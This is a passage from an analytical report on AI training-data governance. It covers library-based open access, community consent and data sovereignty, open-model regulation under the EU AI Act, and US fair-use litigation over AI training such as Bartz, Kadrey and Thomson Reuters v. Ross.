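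Open data may matter more to researchers with no other source. Khan served on the advisory board of the AI Public Interest Corpus project in 2024–25, according to Cleveland State University. Cohen says the project's goal is for research libraries to give academic and non-profit developers access to data from books, which they often can't get now because of legal, technical and financial obstacles.

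### Consent under wider access

Khan's 2021 essay and the 2026 draft are mostly compatible. In the essay she wrote about people who were included in datasets without being asked, and in the draft about people who cannot obtain datasets. She also asked in the essay who is responsible for a dataset that anyone can download, and a library is a much better candidate for that responsibility than an unknown scraper. Libraries record where their collections came from, and some have adopted policies to repair relations with communities from which earlier collectors took material, as *Research Library Collections and AI* describes.

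A third draft connects the two. According to its abstract in Khan's 2024 CV, it is about what the institutions and platforms that host open data owe to marginalised communities. Some of these communities now claim "data sovereignty", the right to govern data that concerns them. Khan proposes to consider harms to groups as well as to individuals, which matters because one member of a community may not be able to consent for the rest.

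The main conflict is over the public domain. Harvard began with books that are out of copyright, which avoids most copyright disputes. But in 2018 Khan had called copyright status a poor guide for traditional knowledge. For example, a missionary's 1880 account of a ceremony that outsiders were not supposed to see would now be out of copyright, and the community would never have owned that copyright. Releasing the book for AI training would repeat the original taking, and the library could not undo the release. The abstract of "Access to Datasets" mentions data governance but not consent or Indigenous communities.

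Communities could keep control over data if access did not always mean an unconditional download. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* contrasts Harvard's gated access with the approach of the Common Pile, a text dataset that the research group EleutherAI released on traditional open-data principles. Gated access lets a library attach a community's conditions to its collections. The library could withhold ethnographic collections until it had consulted the people they describe, or allow language teaching but refuse commercial training.

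This would be slow and imperfect. Nobody can read a million books for sensitive passages, so libraries would have to start with the obviously sensitive collections and rely on communities to report the rest. Once someone has downloaded a file, the library can only control its use by enforcing a contract. Communities would also need to help write the terms. If Harvard sets them alone, people elsewhere still depend on an American institution, which was Khan's worry about American audits.

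### Khan's position on openly released models

An openly released model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer discloses the training data. According to the AI Now Institute's profile of Khan, she was working on the regulation of such models while at Harvard. She appears not to have published a paper on the subject, since neither her 2024 CV nor her more recent Berkman Klein Center profile lists one.

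Her other writing barely discusses open release. In the 2021 essay, she mentions that OpenAI held back GPT-3 over concerns about "malicious" use, but she doesn't say whether that was the right decision. The announcement she cites was about GPT-2, its predecessor. The 2023 brief on the EU AI Act did not consider open-source AI separately, as Open Future noted at the time in *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023).

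Khan would probably oppose exempting open developers from the duties the brief proposes. Those duties start at data collection, and publishing a model's parameters does not change how its developer collected the data. It is harder to guess whether she would want governments to encourage open release. Her 2026 draft warns against leaving "knowledge power" with a few private companies, a common argument for open models, but her 2021 essay shows what people may do with material that comes with no conditions.

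### Scrutiny, competition and exemption

Open release benefits research. Researchers who run a copy of a model on their own machines can repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same system, keep their test questions from the developer, and study the model's internal computations as well as its answers. The drawback, as Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) acknowledges, is that nobody can monitor or moderate what people do with the copies.

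The evidence on competition is mixed. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) cite an October 2025 estimate that open models trailed the best systems by only about three months on average. They note that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had produced models that rivalled Western ones at much lower cost. But the popular open models come from rich companies. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) report that in May 2025 users downloaded one small Llama model from Meta about 6 million times a month, compared with 29,000 for a similar-sized model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They add that most people lack the computing power to run a large model, and they want governments to help provide it.

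Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) go further in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, arguing that claims about openness often distract from how concentrated the industry is. (West, also known as Myers West, was one of Khan's co-authors on the brief.) Open release does seem to increase competition, but mainly among organisations that already have money and engineers.

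Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open developers should not get special legal treatment. Atkinson, who was in-house counsel at the Allen Institute until January 2025, accepts that openness benefits research but points out that not all of Llama's billion downloads were by scientists. Atkinson's main worry is a loophole in which a non-profit gathers personal data under a research exemption, cleans it and releases it under a licence that allows commercial use. A company can then download data that it could not lawfully have collected itself. If someone later asks the non-profit to delete her data, the company still has its copy.

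*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, by Choi, reaches a similar conclusion from accident law, which does not normally exempt charities from liability for injuries they cause. Atkinson would also hold hosting platforms responsible for material they know or should know to be unlawful. That resembles Khan's call in 2021 to clarify the duties of websites that host datasets.

Atkinson's proposed safe harbour is rather narrow, though. It covers only non-profit institutions doing scientific research. They must release their work for non-commercial use and restrict access to verified researchers at non-profit universities or people working under their direction. The Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, is not a university, so its staff could not use the material on their own initiative. Journalists would have the same problem. Atkinson concedes that open development could become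 prohibitively expensive. However, licensed or public-domain data would need no exemption, which is another reason to take Khan's library proposal seriously.

Nobel and colleagues think the argument about "open" and "closed" AI is too crude. They divide a system into eight components, including data, source code, model weights (most of the parameters) and computing power, and consider how opening each one would affect safety, innovation, democratic control and national security. One of their examples is an open image dataset in which an investigator found thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Because the dataset was open, people could download the material, but an outsider was also able to discover it.

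This method suits Khan's concerns better than a general debate about open models. Releasing a model's weights while keeping its training data secret is close to the worst combination for a person whose photograph the developer scraped, because she cannot find out whether her picture is in the dataset and the developer cannot recall the model.

### What the AI Act waives

The EU AI Act exempts openly released models from the two documentation duties if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Models with systemic risk do not get the exemption.

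A separate provision exempts open-source AI systems (finished applications) unless they are high-risk, banned by the Act or subject to its transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine. Atkinson writes that open-source developers are also exempt from those transparency rules, but this appears to be a misreading.

The waiver is hardest to justify where other companies build on open models. A small firm making a recruitment tool can download every parameter and still not know how the developer tested the model or which groups the training data left out.

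Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for treating openness too simply. Their criticism is fair on documentation, but lawmakers did treat data separately from weights. They kept the requirement for a training summary because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its data.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, observe that laws like the Act reward openness while the definition of an open-source model remains ambiguous. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines removed some of the ambiguity by excluding models whose licences forbid commercial use. A developer who took Atkinson's advice and released a model only for non-commercial research would therefore have more documentation duties than one who let anybody use it for profit. The same would apply to a developer who promised an Indigenous community not to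 allow commercial use of a model trained on its recordings.

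## Generative AI and copyright

Whether or not a developer releases its model openly, it has usually copied protected works to train it. In the US, developers mostly defend this copying as fair use, which courts decide case by case. Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (2026) gives the four factors that a court weighs:

- the purpose of the use, where courts favour "transformative" copying, which serves a different purpose from the original, and are less generous to commercial users;
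- the nature of the copyrighted work, since a novel gets stronger protection than an instruction manual;
- the amount copied, and how important that part is to the work;
- the effect on the market for the work.

Copying a whole work weighs against fair use but does not rule it out. Google scanned millions of entire books, and an appeals court held that this was fair use, partly because its search engine showed readers only short extracts. Accolade copied the code of Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and an appeals court held that this was fair use too.

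Courts judge the copies made for training separately from the model's output. They compare the output with the original's protected expression, not its style or subject. A developer might unlawfully copy a million illustrations for training even if the model never reproduces one of them. If the pictures were licensed for training, the output could still infringe if it included near-copies that the licence didn't allow.

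### Harms to artists

"AI Art and its Impact on Artists", a 2023 paper that Khan and Hanna wrote with Harry Jiang, Timnit Gebru and five others, describes how artists were harmed after companies trained image generators on pictures and captions from the internet. The harms include plagiarism, unfair competition and damage to artists' reputations. The paper also reports a chilling effect, with many students giving up art.

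The paper reviews harms that artists have experienced. This is good evidence that the harms occur, but it can't show how common they are or how much income artists have lost. Enrolment figures would be needed to support the claim about students, and even a clear fall in enrolment could have other causes.

Copyright covers these harms unevenly. If a generator reproduces an illustration, the illustrator has an ordinary infringement claim. If a magazine uses a generated picture instead of hiring her, the picture may not resemble anything she drew, and in that case her only copyright claim is about the training copies. If somebody generates offensive pictures in her recognisable style, copyright probably gives her nothing. At a public hearing in April 2023, Edward Hasbrouck of the National Writers Union said he wanted Congress to fill part of this gap with stronger moral rights, which would let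 authors insist on credit and object to prejudicial uses even where training is fair use (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright and AI Literary Works Session*, 2023).

Besides compulsory disclosure, Jiang, Khan and their co-authors recommend tools that help artists keep their work out of training data. Such tools could prevent the copying, whereas disclosure would help the illustrator only afterward. At the hearing, Derek Slater, representing Creative Commons, pointed to robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers a website's owner wants to keep out. Chris Mohr of the Software and Information Industry Association mentioned a "do not train" tag planned for Stable Diffusion. Both work only if scrapers obey them, and robots.txt doesn't cover copies of a picture that fans have reposted on other sites. Glaze, which University of Chicago researchers released in 2023, works without scrapers' cooperation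 by making small changes to a picture that distort what a model learns about its style. But it cannot protect pictures that companies have already scraped.

### Khan's fair use draft

At the same hearing, Khan said she wanted the Copyright Office to consider every step in making an AI tool, rather than only whether somebody copied a work and whether the copying was fair. Rights holders who object to an output often do not know whether to complain to the platform hosting the tool, the developer, or whoever collected the works. Khan extended the EU brief's argument about downstream companies to users, who likewise "lack the capacity to access and understand the core components". She also wanted rules to vary by sector, since programmers, illustrators, fan fiction writers and Wikipedia editors have different customs about sharing.

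One of Khan's remarks challenged a common argument for fair use. Betsy Rosenblatt of the Organization for Transformative Works, which represents fan creators, had said that training only on public-domain works would perpetuate bias and outdated ideas. Khan replied that creative works contain views about communities whatever their copyright status, so a model trained on newer books will reproduce those books' prejudices. She is right that copyright status alone is a poor measure of bias.

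Later that year Khan presented a draft, "Fair Use Considerations for Generative AI Platforms", which her 2024 CV still lists as work in progress. According to its abstract, courts face uncertainty about how far platforms are liable and how much of what users generate will infringe. Khan proposes modifying the fair use analysis to include "decisions from the AI development process", both to identify infringing conduct and to decide who is responsible. Khan also writes in the abstract that generative AI tools infringe "on an unprecedented scale", which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about how much output will infringe, unless she means the copies made for training.

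Most development decisions fit one of the four fair use factors, though the abstract does not go through them. Suppose a company trains a model on fantasy novels. Under the first factor, a court could ask whether the company chose the novels to teach the model English or to sell a tool that writes fantasy novels. The makeup of the dataset bears on the second factor. Under the third, the court could ask whether the company needed whole novels, how many copies it kept and whether it stopped the model from reproducing them. The fourth would depend partly on whether the company had looked into licences and what it knew about likely buyers.

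Courts can already consider all of this, because the statute lists what the analysis "shall include" without excluding other considerations. Khan may therefore not need to modify the test.

Fair use is less suited to deciding who is responsible, because each defendant raises it as a defence for its own conduct. If one company scraped the novels, another trained the model and a third hosts it, a finding that the scraping was not fair use does not make the host liable. The host's liability falls under other rules, such as those on contributing to someone else's infringement. Rosenblatt advised the Copyright Office to treat training, responsibility for outputs and ownership of outputs as "wholly separate questions", and said that mixing them would lead to incoherent results.

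Still, the same evidence can matter to more than one of those questions. Slater thought the user who wrote the prompt is usually responsible when an output infringes. But a user who asks for "a castle at sunset" can't know that the result copies a particular painting. If the developer left hundreds of copies of that painting in the dataset, it made the near-copy more likely, and only the developer could have prevented it. Khan's proposal works better as advice about what evidence to collect than as a change to fair use.

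### Sag's defence of training

Matthew Sag of Emory University, one of the three scholars who rejected calls for disclosure of training data, also takes the main opposing view on fair use. In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024), he argues that copyright protects authors' control over how their original expression reaches the public. A plagiarism detector copies whole essays, but nobody reads them through it. Sag calls such copying "non-expressive use" and thinks the category normally covers a model that learns abstract patterns from books without passing on their wording.

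Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, rejects the claim that models learn only information that copyright doesn't protect. Ard (2025), in *Copyright's Latent Space*, considers the usual test for transformative use a poor fit because it compares the purpose of the copy with that of the original, which is hard for copies made during training.

Sag accepts that large models can memorise and reproduce works. At the hearing, Sy Damle, a lawyer for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that this is very rare. He cited a test in which researchers tried to make an image generator reproduce 350,000 of its training images and succeeded 0.03 per cent of the time. That is about a hundred pictures, and their owners would have a good claim however low the percentage. Sag's suggested remedies are mostly development decisions: removing duplicates, making the keywords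 attached to works more abstract, and controlling the amount of training data relative to the model's size. He wanted the Copyright Office to publish them as best practices.

Sag also concedes that training may be unfair if the developer obtained the works unlawfully, failed to build in safeguards, or produced a system that indirectly substitutes for the originals' expression. A court cannot judge the first two without learning how the developer worked, so applying Sag's test requires much of the inquiry Khan wants.

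Sag and Khan differ more over an illustrator who posted her pictures on a public website and objects that nobody asked before using them to train a model. Suppose the developer scraped the pictures, removed duplicates, and built a model that never reproduces her work. On Sag's account she would probably lose, because the model has not conveyed her expression to anyone. He warns against using fair use as a general tool for balancing AI's social harms and benefits. Khan's proposal would matter most if it changed this result, but the abstract does not state whether it would. Sag's position is stronger under current law, because US copyright includes no general right to refuse every use of a published work. The illustrator's complaint is a reason for a new consent rule, which Congress could write more clearly than judges could.

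Studying how AI is developed could also help the defendants. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* traces the use of large datasets to university researchers, who found over decades that more varied data made models better. It recommends that courts consider this history. The history supports the claim that developers copied works for a technical reason, but it offers much less evidence about whether a company with billions of dollars could have paid for them.

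In its May 2025 report on training, the Copyright Office took a position between the two sides. It thought research and analysis would probably qualify as fair use. But in a passage Currier quotes, it wrote that commercial use of "vast troves" of works to produce competing content goes beyond the established limits of fair use, especially when the works are accessed illegally.

### Bartz and Kadrey

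A month later, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on training language models with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a central library. It later bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes how Judge William Alsup treated these copies separately. He ruled that training was highly transformative and therefore fair, and the authors who sued had not alleged that Anthropic's models gave users infringing copies. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair because each scan replaced a paper copy, but that keeping the pirated books as a permanent library was not fair.

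Alsup gave little weight to the fear that models would flood the market with rival books. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta had looked into licensing books before downloading them from pirate sites. Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat the downloads as a separate use, because Meta made them to train its models. He gave the most weight to market harm. Even if a model never copies a sentence, it might produce so many romance novels that human authors sell fewer. Chhabria thought this "market dilution" could often defeat a fair use defence, but the authors suing Meta had offered no meaningful evidence of it. Tests also showed that Meta's models would reproduce no more than about 50 words of their books at a time, and Chhabria ruled for Meta. He borrowed the term "indirect substitution" from Sag but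 disagreed with Sag's conclusion on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market.

Neither judge approved training in general. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) notes that the rulings do not broadly protect companies that acquire or keep works unlawfully, and they leave room for better evidence of market harm.

*Bartz* looks much like the inquiry Khan proposed. Alsup examined how Anthropic obtained each group of books, what it did with them and why it kept them, and his findings changed the result. *Kadrey* resembles it less. Chhabria considered where the books came from, but the missing evidence was about book sales, and even complete dataset records would not contain it. There is no sign that Khan influenced either ruling, and judges had been analysing intermediate copies since at least the Sega case in 1992.

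According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each book covered, and the settlement received approval in July 2026. Mills calls this a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, which is misleading because Alsup had already found the training to be fair use and the remaining claims were about the pirated copies.

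The settlement also covered only books registered with the Copyright Office. At the 2023 hearing, Cynthia Arato, speaking for news publishers, complained of "tremendous roadblocks" to registering websites that change constantly, and Hasbrouck wanted affordable registration for web content. An illustrator or blogger who never registered her work would gain little from a similar deal, even if she could prove a company copied it.

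### The first appeal

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions in its Westlaw database. The Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of these headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The court gave more weight to Ross having trained its system to compete with Westlaw than to its use of the headnotes to train a model.

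Ross's development decisions were central to Thomson Reuters' case. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* (2026), Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have trained on the judicial opinions it already had. Ross instead got the Westlaw material through a contractor, LegalEase, after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. The use of a contractor illustrates Khan's point about identifying the data's collector as well as the developer.

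The ruling's reach is uncertain. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, distinguishes the case from those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because Ross's tool found existing text and did not write any, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed directly. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, nevertheless thinks the court's reasoning threatens generative AI defendants, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

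Licence fees are the most likely point of conflict. The trial judge in Ross's case counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, even if Thomson Reuters had never sold any (Ballard Spahr, 2025). Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. The objection to counting them is that the argument is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court is trying to decide. But companies now pay for training data, so refusing to count any of those payments looks increasingly artificial.

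The next major test is the combined litigation against OpenAI in New York, which is approaching a decision on fair use. The US government has told the court that training is fair use and that market dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a law professor's blog. The government's view does not bind the judge. Sag has also filed a brief in the case.

Some rights holders are also bringing claims that depend less on fair use. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging among other things that it had bypassed technical protections on their material. US law prohibits bypassing such protections separately from copying, so a court may have to examine how the company collected the articles even if training on them was lawful.
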